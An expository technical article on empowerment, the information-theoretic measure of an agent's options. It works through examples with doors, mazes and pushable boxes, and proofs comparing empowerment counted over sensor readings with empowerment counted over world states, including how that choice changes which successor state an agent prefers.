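# Planning over sensor states and over world states: how what an agent can observe changes the successor it chooses

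## World states, sensor states and successors

A planning agent predicts the states its actions could lead to, rates them, and takes the action with the best-rated result. It can rate the full state of the world, including the hidden parts, or only the readings its sensors would give in that state. When the two ratings favor different actions, two agents with the same body, position and available actions will choose differently if each uses a different rating. The difference is easiest to see in agents that prefer futures with more options, because a count of sensor readings treats options the agent cannot tell apart as one. The evidence comes from hand calculations in small worlds, proofs, simulated agents and thought experiments.

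An earlier version of the idea comes from biology. In books from 1909 on, Jakob von Uexküll described what an animal perceives and what it affects as one closed unit, the *Umwelt*. Feiten (2020) argues in *Mind After Uexküll* that Uexküll meant a world the animal experiences, not just a list of features it can detect. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a way to quantify the idea in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, scoring a situation by how much an agent can do there that its own sensors will later register.

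### The loop between agent and world

*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) describes an agent and its surroundings with four variables: the state of the environment R, the sensor reading S, the agent's memory M and the action A. At each time step, the environment produces a reading S, and the agent picks an action A based on S and M. A and R together then determine the next R or, in a noisy world, the probability of each possible next R. A memoryless agent has no M and picks A from the current S alone. With or without memory, an action can affect later readings only through the environment.

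A *world state* is one value of R. It fully describes the environment at one moment, including the parts no sensor detects. A *sensor state*, or *reading*, is one value of S. The *successor* is the state an action leads to next, so an agent choosing between two doors is choosing between two successors. In writing about agents that build or rewrite other agents, "successor" also means the new agent; the phrase *successor agent* distinguishes this meaning.

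The *sensor map* is the rule that gives the reading for each world state. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, call it the observation function and allow it to be noisy. For each action and each state the action leads to, their function gives a probability for every reading. In their running example, a robot moves through an office building where a corridor sometimes looks to it like a corner, and a T-junction like an L-junction. Without noise, the sensor map is a lookup table with one reading for each world state.

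A lookup table can still lose information, because many world states can share an entry. Whitehead and Ballard (1991) named this *aliasing* in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error* and showed how it can spoil the choice of a successor. Their example world is a row of eight states with a reward at the right-hand end, so the best policy is to step right every time. They gave a learning agent a sensor under which the third and sixth states look the same. The agent learns a single value for the shared reading, between the low value of the third state and the high value of the sixth. In the fourth state, it comes to prefer stepping left over stepping right, because the third state looks the same as the sixth, which is near the reward. The agent drifted away from the correct policy even when they started it on that policy.

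*Partial observability* means that an agent's current sensor reading does not determine the world state. The usual remedy is to give the agent memory. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) gives an example in which an agent must take action a in one state and action b in another to reach its target, but both states give the same reading. A memoryless agent with a fixed rule takes the same action in both states, so it never reaches the target. An agent that remembers taking a can then take b.

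A more systematic use of memory is the *belief state*, the agent's probability distribution over world states given everything it has observed and done. Kaelbling and colleagues compute one for a row of four cells in which the third is the goal and the other three look identical. Moves succeed nine times in ten and otherwise go the opposite way. Suppose the agent starts out equally unsure between the three non-goal cells, steps east and does not see the goal. Its probabilities for cells 1, 2 and 4 are now 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After another step east without seeing the goal, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The agent can now tell that it is probably at the east end, even though its sensor reading never changed. A belief state computed this way contains all the past information relevant to the present world state, so an agent can plan over beliefs when it cannot plan over world states directly.

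### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

Counting options through a noisy sensor takes three ideas from information theory, all of them in bits.

*Entropy* is the uncertainty about an outcome before anyone sees it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Tossing a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while tossing a two-headed coin has an entropy of 0 because it always lands heads.

*Mutual information* is the amount by which seeing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another:

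I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

The last term is the average uncertainty about X that remains after seeing Y. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin behind a screen and calls out heads or tails. The call supplies 1 bit of information about the toss if the caller is honest, and 0 bits if the caller always says "heads".

*Channel capacity* is the most mutual information a sender can get through a channel by choosing how often to send each signal:

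C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y)

If the sender places the coin heads up every time instead of tossing it, the honest caller's shout carries no information. The capacity is still 1 bit, because it depends on the channel and not on how she uses it, and she could have placed the coin each way half the time. If the caller gets one coin in ten wrong, whichever side is up, the capacity falls to about 0.53 bits.

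### Empowerment

*Empowerment* treats the agent as the sender and its own later sensor as the receiver. The signal is a sequence of n actions, and what arrives at the other end is the reading n steps on. From a world state r, the n-step empowerment is

Eₙ(r) = max over p(aⁿ) of I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ | r)

where Aⁿ is the sequence of actions and Sₜ₊ₙ the reading after the last of them. The number n is the *horizon*, the number of steps ahead that the rating takes into account. In the usual version the agent fixes the whole sequence in advance and does not adjust it along the way. The result is a measure of the options "available and visible to the organism", in the words of Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*.

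The maximum in the formula is over what the agent *could* do. An agent that seeks empowerment computes this maximum for each successor and moves to the one where it is highest, but it need not then use the options it has gained. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a hiker. A hiker who seeks potential empowerment, which is the maximum in the formula, climbs to a peak from which many trails lead down. Effective empowerment is the information that a particular way of behaving actually passes on, and the hiker gets it by setting off down one trail or another.

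In a deterministic world the formula shrinks to a count. Each action sequence has exactly one resulting reading, so anyone who knows the sequence has no uncertainty left about the reading, and the mutual information equals the entropy of the reading. That entropy is largest when all the reachable readings are equally likely. The agent can make them so by picking one sequence for each reading and mixing those sequences evenly. With N equally likely readings the entropy is log₂ N, and so Salge and colleagues arrive at

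Eₙ(r) = log₂ (number of distinguishable readings reachable in n steps)

In the 2005 paper, Klyubin and colleagues say that an agent with a hundred actions has no control over the world if it always perceives the same result (log₂ 1 = 0). An agent that can reliably bring about two states it can tell apart has two options, or 1 bit. A box that the agent can push but cannot see therefore adds nothing to the agent's score.

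*State empowerment* is the same quantity with the later world state in place of the later reading:

Eₙ(r), state version = max over p(aⁿ) of I(Aⁿ; Rₜ₊ₙ | r)

In a deterministic world, this is the logarithm of the number of world states reachable in n steps. Csaky (2026), in *Prediction and Empowerment*, compares the log-count of sensor readings with the log-count of world states.

The literature uses the word "empowerment" loosely. Ji and colleagues use it for the state version and credit the 2005 work with a formula about the future state, although the formula in the 2005 papers uses the future sensor reading. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) also works with states the agent fully observes, but notes that the original definition measured control over sensor observations. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) keeps the sensor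 in the formula, which reduces to the state version when the sensor reports the full state. The two quantities are equal in that case, so the loose naming does no harm, but under partial observability it can hide a change in which successor the agent prefers.

### Two doors

An agent stands in a hall with a door on its left and a door on its right. Each door leads to a room and locks behind the agent, which then has four actions. The left room is dark and has a dial on the wall. Each action turns the dial to a different position, but the agent's sensor cannot detect the position and always reports "dark room". The right room has a lamp. Actions 1 and 2 switch it on, actions 3 and 4 switch it off, and the sensor reports whether it is on. The horizon is one step, counted from inside the room.

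| Successor | Reachable world states | State empowerment | Reachable readings | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | 4 | 2 bits | 1 | 0 bits |
| Right room | 2 | 1 bit | 2 | 1 bit |

Going left scores 2 bits if an agent counts world states and 0 if it counts readings, while going right scores 1 bit either way. An agent that counts world states therefore goes left, and one that counts readings goes right. Neither has made a mistake, and both may have the same perfect map of the building.

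Small changes to the set-up reverse the result. If the left room is lit, the sensor can read the dial, and the number of readings available there rises from one to four. The agent that counts readings now also prefers left, though it can do no more to the dial than before. It also prefers left if the room stays dark but each dial position triggers a different sound one step later, because with a horizon of two steps it can again reach four readings there.

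The other founding paper of 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's *Empowerment*, allows the agent's memory to count alongside or in place of its current sensor reading. If the reading includes the agent's memory of its last action, all four actions have distinguishable results in both rooms, and the doors tie at 2 bits. Salge and colleagues warn more generally that an agent that senses every action it has ever taken gets the same score everywhere, so it can no longer use the score to guide any choice.

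### What the agent knows, what it can tell apart, what it wants

"The agent cannot see the dial" could describe a limit on what the agent knows now, on what it will be able to tell apart later, or on what its goal can refer to. Arguments about sensors and planning often conflate these limits, though an agent can easily have one without the others.

Empowerment depends on what the agent knows now, which is represented by its belief state. Suppose a lamp is in full view and there are two unmarked buttons, one that turns it on and one that turns it off. An agent that knows which button is which has 1 bit of empowerment. An agent that doesn't know must average over the two possible wirings. Each button then gives "on" half the time, so the capacity is 0, even though the agent will see whether the lamp is on. Salge and colleagues give the general rule that empowerment computed with no knowledge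 of the present state is never higher than the average computed with partial knowledge, which is never higher than the average computed with full knowledge.

Which world states the agent can tell apart at the horizon depends on its sensor map there. At the two doors, the agent knows exactly what the present world state is and where the dial will end up. It still scores the left room at 0, because the score depends on how many different readings are possible later, and that room allows only one. Raising the score would take a different sensor rather than more knowledge of the present state.

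The kind of goal an agent has is a separate matter. An *observation-based goal* depends only on the agent's readings, while an *environment-based goal* depends on the world state, whether or not the agent can observe it. An agent whose goal is to leave the dial at position 3 will go left, take the right action and succeed, without getting a reading that confirms it. An agent whose goal is the reading "lamp on" will be satisfied by anything that produces that reading, whatever the dial's position.

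Klyubin and colleagues argue for scoring by readings. A neurosurgeon may notice that you can make a particular neuron in your brain fire, but if you never perceive the result, directly or indirectly, you will never know that you have this control. They conclude that an agent's behavior should depend on what it perceives, not on how things look from a "god's eye view". This is a good reason to leave out control that the agent cannot know about, but a weaker reason to leave out the dial, since the agent knows from its map that it controls the dial and lacks only confirmation.

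The standard frameworks also combine what the agent knows and what its goal depends on in nearly opposite ways. Kaelbling and colleagues' planner may know very little about the present world state, but its reward depends on that state and on the action, so its goal is environment-based. Salge and colleagues mostly take the true world state as known when they compute empowerment, but they count only sensor readings.

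## Worked calculations: a maze, a box and an agent that cannot see the box

The example of the two doors is invented and uses round numbers. Klyubin and colleagues published the first calculations of this kind in 2005, for the empowerment of every cell in two small grid worlds, a maze and an open grid with a box in it. Salge and colleagues reproduced the results in 2013 and added a warning about horizons that are too long and sensors that are too detailed. Both worlds are deterministic, so each score is the logarithm of a count, and the smaller counts are easy to check on squared paper.

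### The maze

The maze is a square of 10 by 10 cells with walls between some of them. At each step the agent either stays put or tries to move to one of the four neighboring cells, and a wall between the cells blocks the move. Its sensor gives its exact position. Nothing in the maze moves except the agent, so its position is the whole world state, and counting sensor readings gives the same number as counting world states.

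With a horizon of five steps, empowerment in the maze ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits. Raising 2 to these powers gives the number of cells the agent can reach, which is 11 from the worst starting cell and 46 from the best. On an endless grid without walls, it could reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps, or 61 in five. The walls and outer edge therefore reduce the number of reachable cells by about a quarter even from the best starting cell.

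The scores depend on the horizon. With one step, the agent can reach from 2 to 5 cells, depending on where it starts, and the score reflects only the walls that touch its own cell. As Salge and colleagues point out, an agent locked in a small room can then score as well as one in an open field. With ten steps, the agent can reach from about 23 to 85 cells, and the cells with high scores are central in the maze as a whole. Klyubin and colleagues compared the ten-step scores with each cell's average distance to all the others and found that, roughly, the shorter the distance, the higher the score. This is a little surprising, since the score covers only what lies within ten steps of a cell, while the average distance covers the whole maze.

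The match between empowerment and average distance depends on the maze being similar throughout. Something very different just beyond the horizon would change the average distance without changing empowerment. A predator would also disrupt the match. Klyubin and colleagues suggest treating a dead agent as one whose actions all have the same effect, so being eaten would reduce empowerment to zero but leave the distances between cells unchanged.

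### Four worlds with a box

The second world is an endless open grid with one box in it. The agent has the same five actions as in the maze and always senses its own position. Klyubin and colleagues varied whether the agent can push the box and whether its sensor also gives the box's position. If the agent steps into the cell of a pushable box, the box slides one cell in the same direction. If the box is immovable, the step fails. The table gives the five-step scores across the grid, with the number of distinguishable outcomes in brackets.

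| | Agent does not see the box | Agent sees the box |
|---|---|---|
| Box immovable | 5.86 to 5.93 bits (58 to 61), lower near the box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits (58 to 61), lower near the box |
| Box pushable | 5.93 bits everywhere (61) | 5.93 to 7.79 bits (61 to 221), higher near the box |

The dip around an immovable box is shallow. An agent standing right beside the box loses three of its 61 reachable cells: the one the box occupies and, because walking around the box takes two extra steps, the two farthest cells in line behind it. Seeing the box doesn't change the count, because the box never moves and a sensor for its position would give the same reading after every sequence of actions.

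An agent that cannot see an immovable box can still detect it, because its steps fail there. Klyubin and colleagues note that the agent could infer from the changed effect of its actions that something in the world is different. The two identical maps assume that whoever computes them knows where the box is. An agent that had to compute its own score would not know about the dip until it bumped into the box.

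If the agent cannot see a pushable box, every cell scores log₂ 61, because the box always gives way and the agent moves through the grid as if the box were absent. This uniform map depends on the box never blocking the agent. A box with a wall behind it would stop the agent, which would then sense the box indirectly through its own position.

If the agent sees the pushable box, the map has a peak. The agent can reach the same 61 cells as before, but many of them now count more than once because it can arrive with the box in different places. The best position gives 221 outcomes, more than three and a half times the number far from the box. Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv recalculated this world in *On Preferred States of Agents* (2008) and got nearly the same range. Their peak is where the agent starts on top of the box. From there it can step down on any side and push the box, but it can never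 climb back up.

A later experiment with language-model agents also found higher empowerment with movable boxes than with fixed ones. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner placed an agent in the corner of a five-by-five grid. Empowerment was very low when immovable boxes left the agent only two squares to move between, higher when there was an open route, and highest when the agent was enclosed by boxes it could move. They measured how much the agents' actual behavior influenced later world states, so their result supports the effect of being able to push the boxes but does not test whether seeing them matters.

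### The same calculation in two steps

Five steps give 3,125 action sequences, but two steps give only 25, few enough to list by hand. Suppose the box is in the cell directly east of the agent. In two steps on an open grid, the agent can reach its own cell, the four cells next to it and the eight cells two steps away, a total of 13 cells, or 3.70 bits.

If the box is pushable and the agent cannot see it, that is the whole calculation. The agent has 13 distinguishable outcomes.

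If the agent sees the box, an outcome is a pair of positions, one for the agent and one for the box. In ten of the 13 cells the box can end up in only one place. The other three cells each split into two outcomes:

- **The starting cell.** If the agent stays put twice, the box doesn't move. If it steps east and then back west, the box ends up one cell farther east.
- **The cell to the northeast.** If the agent goes north and then east, it passes above the box. If it goes east first, it pushes the box and then turns north.
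- **The cell to the southeast.** The same two routes exist on the other side.

The cell where the box started does not split, because the agent can enter it only by pushing the box out. The cell beyond it does not split either, because the agent can reach it only by pushing the box twice. The total is 16 outcomes, or 4 bits.

If the box is immovable, the agent cannot enter the box's cell. It also cannot reach the cell behind the box in time, because going around takes four steps. That leaves 11 reachable cells, or 3.46 bits, whether or not the agent sees the box.

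In the pushable world, the agent can reach 16 world states whether or not it sees the box, because its pushes have the same effects either way. Salge and colleagues make this point about the five-step maps, where seeing the box lets the agent tell more outcomes apart but makes no new ones possible. State empowerment next to the box is therefore 4 bits in both versions, and only the score that counts readings changes, from 3.70 bits for the blind agent to 4 for the sighted one.

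Repeating the count from other starting positions gives a small map.

| Where the agent starts | Pushable, unseen | Pushable, seen | Immovable |
|---|---|---|---|
| On top of the box | 13 | 17 | 13 |
| Next to the box | 13 | 16 | 11 |
| Diagonally next to the box | 13 | 14 | 12 |
| Two cells away in a straight line | 13 | 13 | 12 |
| Farther away | 13 | 13 | 13 |

Suppose an agent stands two cells west of the box and moves to whichever successor has the highest two-step score. If it can push the box and see it, a step east leads to a state with 16 outcomes and every other action leads to one with 13, so it walks up to the box. If the box is immovable, a step east leads to a state with 11 outcomes, staying put to one with 12 and any other step to one with 13, so the agent moves north, south or west. If the box is pushable but unseen, all five actions lead to states with 13 outcomes, so the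 agent has no reason to prefer any of them. An agent that counted world states would walk up to the pushable box whether or not it could see it.

### When every state scores the same

The blind agent's map is flat because its sensor provides too little information. Ratings can also be flat when an agent can do or sense too much.

With a horizon of 100 steps, the agent can reach all 100 cells of the maze from any starting cell, so every cell scores log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. This is the highest possible score in the maze, but it no longer helps the agent choose a successor, because every successor offers the same options.

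A sensor that records every past action has the same effect at any horizon. Each of the 3,125 five-step sequences produces a different reading, even if the agent spends all five steps walking into a wall. Every state therefore scores log₂ 3125, or 11.61 bits, and the map no longer shows the maze, the open grid or the box.

Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". An agent that knows everything and can do everything finds no structure in the world to guide it. The name refers to the gods in the Trojan War, who had to act through human fighters with limited knowledge and power. Salge and colleagues conclude that empowerment is useful only to an agent with limits on what it can sense and do, and they leave open how to choose those limits.

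The problem also sets in early in other calculations. Anthony and colleagues built a network of 400,000 nodes in which a few nodes have very many links, so that most nodes are only a few steps apart. As they increased the horizon from two steps to seven, the score hit a ceiling among the best-connected nodes and no longer distinguished them well. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (Schneider, Krug and colleagues, 2025) reports that the score is already mostly uniform across a small grid world at a horizon of 32 steps.

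A horizon can also be too short. In the box world, Anthony and colleagues found that the score is constant wherever the box is out of reach, so it cannot guide an agent that starts far away toward the box. They suggest starting with the shortest horizon and lengthening it only if the agent sees no differences between states. Between the two extremes, the horizon can change which state rates highest. In Ji and colleagues' grid of two rooms joined by a door, the centers of the rooms can rate highly at a short horizon, while at a longer one the highest ratings are at or near the door.

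Schneider and colleagues avoid picking a single horizon by adding up the scores for many of them, with less weight on the longer ones:

E_λ(r) = Σ λᵏ Eₖ₊₁(r), for k from 0 to H

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, and H is the length of an episode. If the long horizons give every state the same score, the ranking depends only on the shorter ones. This solves the problem in the 100-step maze, but it doesn't help the agent that records its own actions. At each horizon, that agent's score is the same in every state, so any weighted sum of its scores is too.

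Text creates a related problem, as Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner found with their language-model agents. One world state can produce many readings, because the same position can be described as "the agent is at (1,2)" or as "located at x=1, y=2". Suppose each of the 13 cells in the two-step example had two descriptions and the world picked one at random. A simple count would find 26 readings, but the agent's empowerment would still be log₂ 13, because the agent does not control which description it gets. The shortcut of counting readings works only if the sensor has no noise. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* handles the problem by training a network to place descriptions with the same meaning close together before estimating empowerment.

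### Choosing which readings count

Because the sensor changes the map this much, a designer can use it to steer the agent. Salge and colleagues propose computing empowerment from only part of the sensor input. To make the agent act on where it can go, the designer counts only the location readings. To make it seek out the box, the designer adds the box's position. The agent's body, actions and world stay the same, and the designer doesn't have to write a reward for pushing boxes.

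Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, tried this in a three-dimensional world of blocks that the agent can pick up and put down. The agent knows the full state of the world, including the position of every block, but when it rates an action, it compares the possible outcomes only by its own location. Rearranging blocks therefore improves a rating only if it lets the agent reach more places. Salge and colleagues expect that an agent that also sensed the blocks around it would have reasons to build other kinds of structures.

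The formula gives the same result whether the agent cannot detect a difference or the designer has told it to ignore one. An agent that sees the pushable box perfectly, but whose score leaves the box out, has the same flat map as the blind agent, so we can't tell from a flat map which agent produced it. If the designer had excluded the box, a better camera would not change the map.

Robot designers make similar choices today. *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (2026) describes a method for teaching a four-legged robot a range of behaviors that an observer could tell apart. The training uses several discriminators, which are networks that predict the robot's current behavior from its observations. Each discriminator gets its own part of the observations and computes its own reward, so the designers decide how the behaviors should differ. Klyubin and colleagues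 instead let simulated evolution choose the sensors.

One drawback of steering by readings is that empowerment rewards readings that respond to the agent, whether or not they are informative. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) works through an exact example. A machine has an alarm that will either ring once after an unknown delay or never ring. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes. In inspection mode, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and the display then goes dark. In play mode, it does not find out, but the display stays on and shows a digit that depends on which button the agent presses, in a color the machine picks at random.

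The live display has four possible readings, two digits in two colors. The agent controls only the digit, so its empowerment is 1 bit when the future observation used in the calculation is a display reading. Its empowerment is 0 when that observation is the alarm, which the agent cannot affect, or when the display is dark. An agent that maximizes its long-run average empowerment, or a discounted total of it, therefore always chooses play mode.

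It gives up a lot of information by doing so. Viteri and colleagues show that the inspecting agent could simulate everything it missed on the display, because it knows the rule the display follows. The playing agent can't simulate the information it missed, because no finite period of silence rules out a later alarm. Counting only the alarm readings would not help, because both modes would then score 0 after the initial choice.

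How much this counts against empowerment depends on what one wants from it. Salge and colleagues say that empowerment is meant for identifying good states once the agent knows how the world works, and that it complements measures of curiosity. On that view, the playing agent did what it was built to do. But the example shows that a designer cannot rely on an agent with plenty of visible options to also learn about the world.

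### How much a small world can show

The box world shows that changing only the sensor can change how an agent ranks successors, since the actions, the physics and the reachable world states all stay fixed. Readers can check this by listing the 25 two-step sequences. The change is milder than in the two-door example, where the agent that counts readings preferred the opposite successor. Here it only becomes indifferent to which way it goes.

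The calculations don't show how often this happens in richer worlds. Klyubin and colleagues chose a grid with a single movable object and a sensor that leaves out exactly that object, which is close to the best case for the effect. In a world with many objects, hidden ones might bump into visible ones and so change the readings, or their effects might average out across the available actions. Counting every case soon becomes impractical. The agent in the block world has 12 actions and looks 15 steps ahead, which gives about 15 quadrillion sequences, so Salge and colleagues sampled 1,000 of them for each state they rated. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the full count with a learned estimate that works directly from images. Where they could compute both, the estimate led to the same behavior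 as the exact calculation. They had no exact answer to compare it with in the larger worlds, where the frequency of the effect is still an open question.

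## Proofs about counting options through a sensor

A proof covers every world that meets its assumptions, not only the few small worlds in the maze and box calculations. The proofs about empowerment are mostly short, and they treat the sensor's two uses separately. The agent uses the sensor first to learn about the present world state and later to tell outcomes apart.

### What the present reading is worth

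An agent's *context* is whatever it knows about the world state before it acts. Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, supplied the proof behind the rule that Salge and colleagues give for agents that know more or less about the present state. In symbols, the rule is

E_free ≤ E(K) ≤ E(R)

E_free is the score without context, when the agent knows only how likely each world state is. E(K) is the average score with a partial context K, such as being somewhere in the north of a building, and E(R) is the average score when the agent knows the world state.

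In the proof, an agent that doesn't know the world state faces a blend of channels, one for each state it might be in. For any fixed way of choosing actions, the blend carries at most as much information as the separate channels carry on average, because blending makes the effects of different actions more alike. An agent that knows the state gets at least that average, and it can also choose its actions differently in each state. Capdepuy derives this from Jensen's inequality, a general rule about averages of convex functions.

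The lamp with two unmarked buttons shows the largest possible effect for two buttons. Suppose a hidden switch, equally likely to be up or down, sets the wiring. When the switch is up, button 1 turns the lamp on and button 2 turns it off. When it is down, button 1 turns the lamp off and button 2 turns it on.

| What the agent knows | Chance that button 1 gives "on" | Chance that button 2 gives "on" | Empowerment |
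|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the switch | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| A hint of "up" that is right nine times in ten | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.53 bits |
| The switch is up | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |

The lamp, the buttons and the view of the lamp are the same in all three rows. Capdepuy describes this case as an XOR gate, a circuit whose output is 1 when its two inputs differ. The agent sets one input and the world sets the other.

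Showing the agent the switch *after* it presses a button also restores the full bit. The later reading then includes both the lamp and the switch, so anyone who sees it can work out which button the agent pressed. The agent still couldn't have turned the lamp on at will. A bit of empowerment therefore means that the agent can identify its choice from the later reading, which is not always the same as being able to pick the outcome.

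Context often adds less than a full bit of empowerment. Capdepuy puts an agent in a corridor of three cells, where it can step left, step right or stay. If it is equally likely to be at either end and doesn't know which, it has 0.58 bits of empowerment, compared with 1 bit if it knows. In a corridor of two cells, knowing its position adds nothing, because "left" always takes it to the left cell and "right" to the right cell. An agent can also gain context without a sensor. After stepping left twice in the three-cell corridor, it must be in the left cell, so its empowerment is 1 bit.

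The inequality compares averages, so learning more can lower the score in a particular case. Suppose the panel has no hidden switch, but there is an even chance that the lamp's battery is dead. An agent that hasn't checked the battery scores 0.32 bits. If it checks, it scores 1 bit with a good battery and 0 with a dead one, because a dead battery leaves it no control. Checking raises the average score to 0.5 bits but lowers the score when the battery is dead.

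An agent that chooses successors by empowerment needs at least some context. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* makes the point that context-free empowerment measures only a general ability, so it doesn't distinguish one state of the environment from another. But the agent rarely needs to know the whole world state. Salge and colleagues define the smallest sufficient context as the K with the lowest entropy among those that give the full score:

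K_opt = the K with the smallest H(K) such that E(K) = E(R)

At the panel, K_opt is the position of the switch, which takes 1 bit no matter how much else is in the room. In the two-cell corridor, K_opt is empty.

An agent can also find such a context from its own experience. Capdepuy describes an experiment by Klyubin with an AIBO, Sony's robot dog, which could move its head up or down and sense the distance to whatever was in front of it. Sometimes that was a book. Klyubin evolved a small automaton to process the robot's past actions and readings, selecting for higher empowerment without explicitly rewarding detection of the book. The automaton came to track whether the book was there, which is roughly 1 bit of information.

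### What the later reading can lose

Now suppose the agent knows the present world state and only its later reading is in doubt. Its actions A lead to a world state R, and R produces a reading S. Anyone who knows R learns nothing more about the actions from S, so

I(A;R) = I(A;S) + I(A;R|S)

The last term is what the world state still reveals about the actions to someone who has already seen the reading. It can't be negative, so I(A;S) is at most I(A;R) for every way of choosing actions. That includes the way that maximizes I(A;S), which gives

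empowerment ≤ state empowerment

A sensor can merge an agent's options but can't add any. This is the *data-processing inequality* applied to an agent, and it holds for noisy sensors too. Without noise, it follows from counting. Each reachable world state gives one reading, so there can't be more distinct readings than reachable states.

Capdepuy also proves that the sensor's capacity is an upper limit on empowerment. An agent whose sensor has only two possible readings has at most 1 bit of empowerment, however many things it can do. Empowerment can fall well below both limits. In Capdepuy's example, an agent can see but can only affect the world by making sounds. It has no empowerment because it can't see sounds.

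In a deterministic world, the two scores are equal exactly when no two *reachable* world states share a reading. A sensor can therefore miss most of the world without making the scores differ, as long as it misses only what the agent can't change. In a noisy world, reachable states can also share a reading without making the scores differ if the states differ only in ways that give no further information about the agent's actions, such as whether it is raining outside.

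These results don't determine the order of the successors, because the sensor can remove a different number of bits from each. At the two doors, it removes 2 bits from the dark room and none from the lamp room, which reverses their order. In general, two successors trade places when the sensor removes more bits from the leader than the sum of its lead and the bits removed from the other. In the box world, the blind agent's loss exactly equaled the lead that a pushable box would have given, so the successors tied.

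### How much an agent loses by using the wrong score

Csaky limits the gap between the two scores from both sides. With C_R for the capacity from actions to the final world state and C_S for the capacity from actions to the final reading,

−max H(S|R) ≤ C_R − C_S ≤ max H(R|S)

Each maximum ranges over all probability distributions on the available action sequences. The right-hand side is the most uncertainty about the world state that can remain once the reading is known, and the left-hand side is the most uncertainty about the reading that can remain once the world state is known. If the world state determines the reading, the left-hand side is 0, which recovers the data-processing inequality.

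In a deterministic world with a noiseless sensor, max H(R|S) is the logarithm of the largest number of reachable world states that share a reading. Behind the left door, four dial positions share one reading, so the limit on the gap is 2 bits, and the gap equals it. The gap can also be smaller than the limit. If a room has five reachable states and four of them share a reading, the score is 2.32 bits over world states and 1 bit over sensor readings, so the gap is 1.32 bits, while the limit is still 2 bits.

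A large gap matters only if it changes which successor the agent picks. Csaky's regret-transfer theorem deals with this. Write D for the part of a successor's state empowerment that the sensor hides, so that state empowerment is empowerment plus D. If an agent picks one successor when another has the highest state empowerment, it loses

[empowerment of best − empowerment of chosen] + [D of best − D of chosen]

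An agent that picks the successor with the highest empowerment makes the first bracket zero or negative. Its loss is therefore at most the largest D minus the smallest D. If the successor it picks is only within η bits of the highest empowerment, this bound rises by η bits. Csaky states the theorem for any two scores between 0 and 1, but the same proof works for scores measured in bits.

The table applies it to the two doors and to two variants. In the first, the lamp is broken and always off. In the second, the dial has only two positions, and the four actions in the right room set the lamp and a hidden latch in every combination.

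| Set-up | Left: state empowerment, empowerment, D | Right: state empowerment, empowerment, D | Limit on the loss | Loss if the agent goes right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original doors | 2, 0, 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Broken lamp | 2, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Two-position dial, hidden latch | 1, 0, 1 | 2, 1, 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |

At the original doors, the agent that counts readings goes right and loses 1 bit of state empowerment. The limit on this loss is 2 bits because it leaves out the right room's 1-bit advantage on the agent's own score. With the broken lamp, both rooms score 0 on readings, so the agent is indifferent between them, and if it goes right it loses 2 bits, which equals the limit. With the latch, the sensor hides the same nonzero amount behind each door, so the agent that counts readings and the agent that counts states both go right.

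The original doors also illustrate Csaky's warning that a small gap between the two scores at the option an agent picked is little reassurance. The scores agree perfectly behind the right door, yet the agent that went there still lost a bit that was available behind the other door.

Together, the two results imply that in a deterministic world, if no reading covers more than k reachable world states, D is between 0 and log₂ k. An agent that counts readings therefore gives up at most log₂ k bits of state empowerment, whatever successors it is offered. This bound is 1 bit when look-alike states come in pairs.

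### Acting on readings along the way

So far the agent has fixed its whole action sequence in advance, as in *open-loop* empowerment. In the *closed-loop* version, the agent can choose later actions in response to readings it gets on the way.

Feedback can add options, as the panel with the hidden switch shows. Suppose the agent gets two presses and only the lamp's final state counts. If it fixes both presses in advance, the last one turns the lamp on half the time, and the agent has 0 bits. If it can look at the lamp between presses, it can press button 1 and learn from the result how the switch is set. It can then choose whether the lamp ends up on or off, which is 1 bit.

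Feedback also links the sensor's two uses, because the reading after one step is the reading the agent has when it chooses the next. A better sensor can therefore increase what the agent can bring about, as well as show it more of the results. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, which compares readings and world states for the same set of possible behaviors. Csaky remarks that the two-sided limit also applies to closed loops, with whole policies in place of action sequences.

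Measuring influence is harder with feedback, because the actions now depend on the readings as well as the other way round. Imagine a light that flashes at random and an agent that copies each flash with a button that does nothing. Actions and readings share a lot of information, but none of it comes from the agent's influence. Capdepuy deals with this by using *directed information*, which James Massey introduced in 1990:

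I(Aⁿ → Sⁿ) = Σ I(A₁…Aᵢ ; Sᵢ | S₁…Sᵢ₋₁), for i from 1 to n

Each term measures how much the actions so far help predict the next reading, given the earlier readings. Every term is 0 for the copying agent.

This sum counts every reading along the way, while the usual empowerment formula counts only the last. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) gives both definitions. Their values can differ even without feedback. At a panel with known wiring, two presses give 1 bit if only the final lamp reading counts and 2 bits if both readings count.

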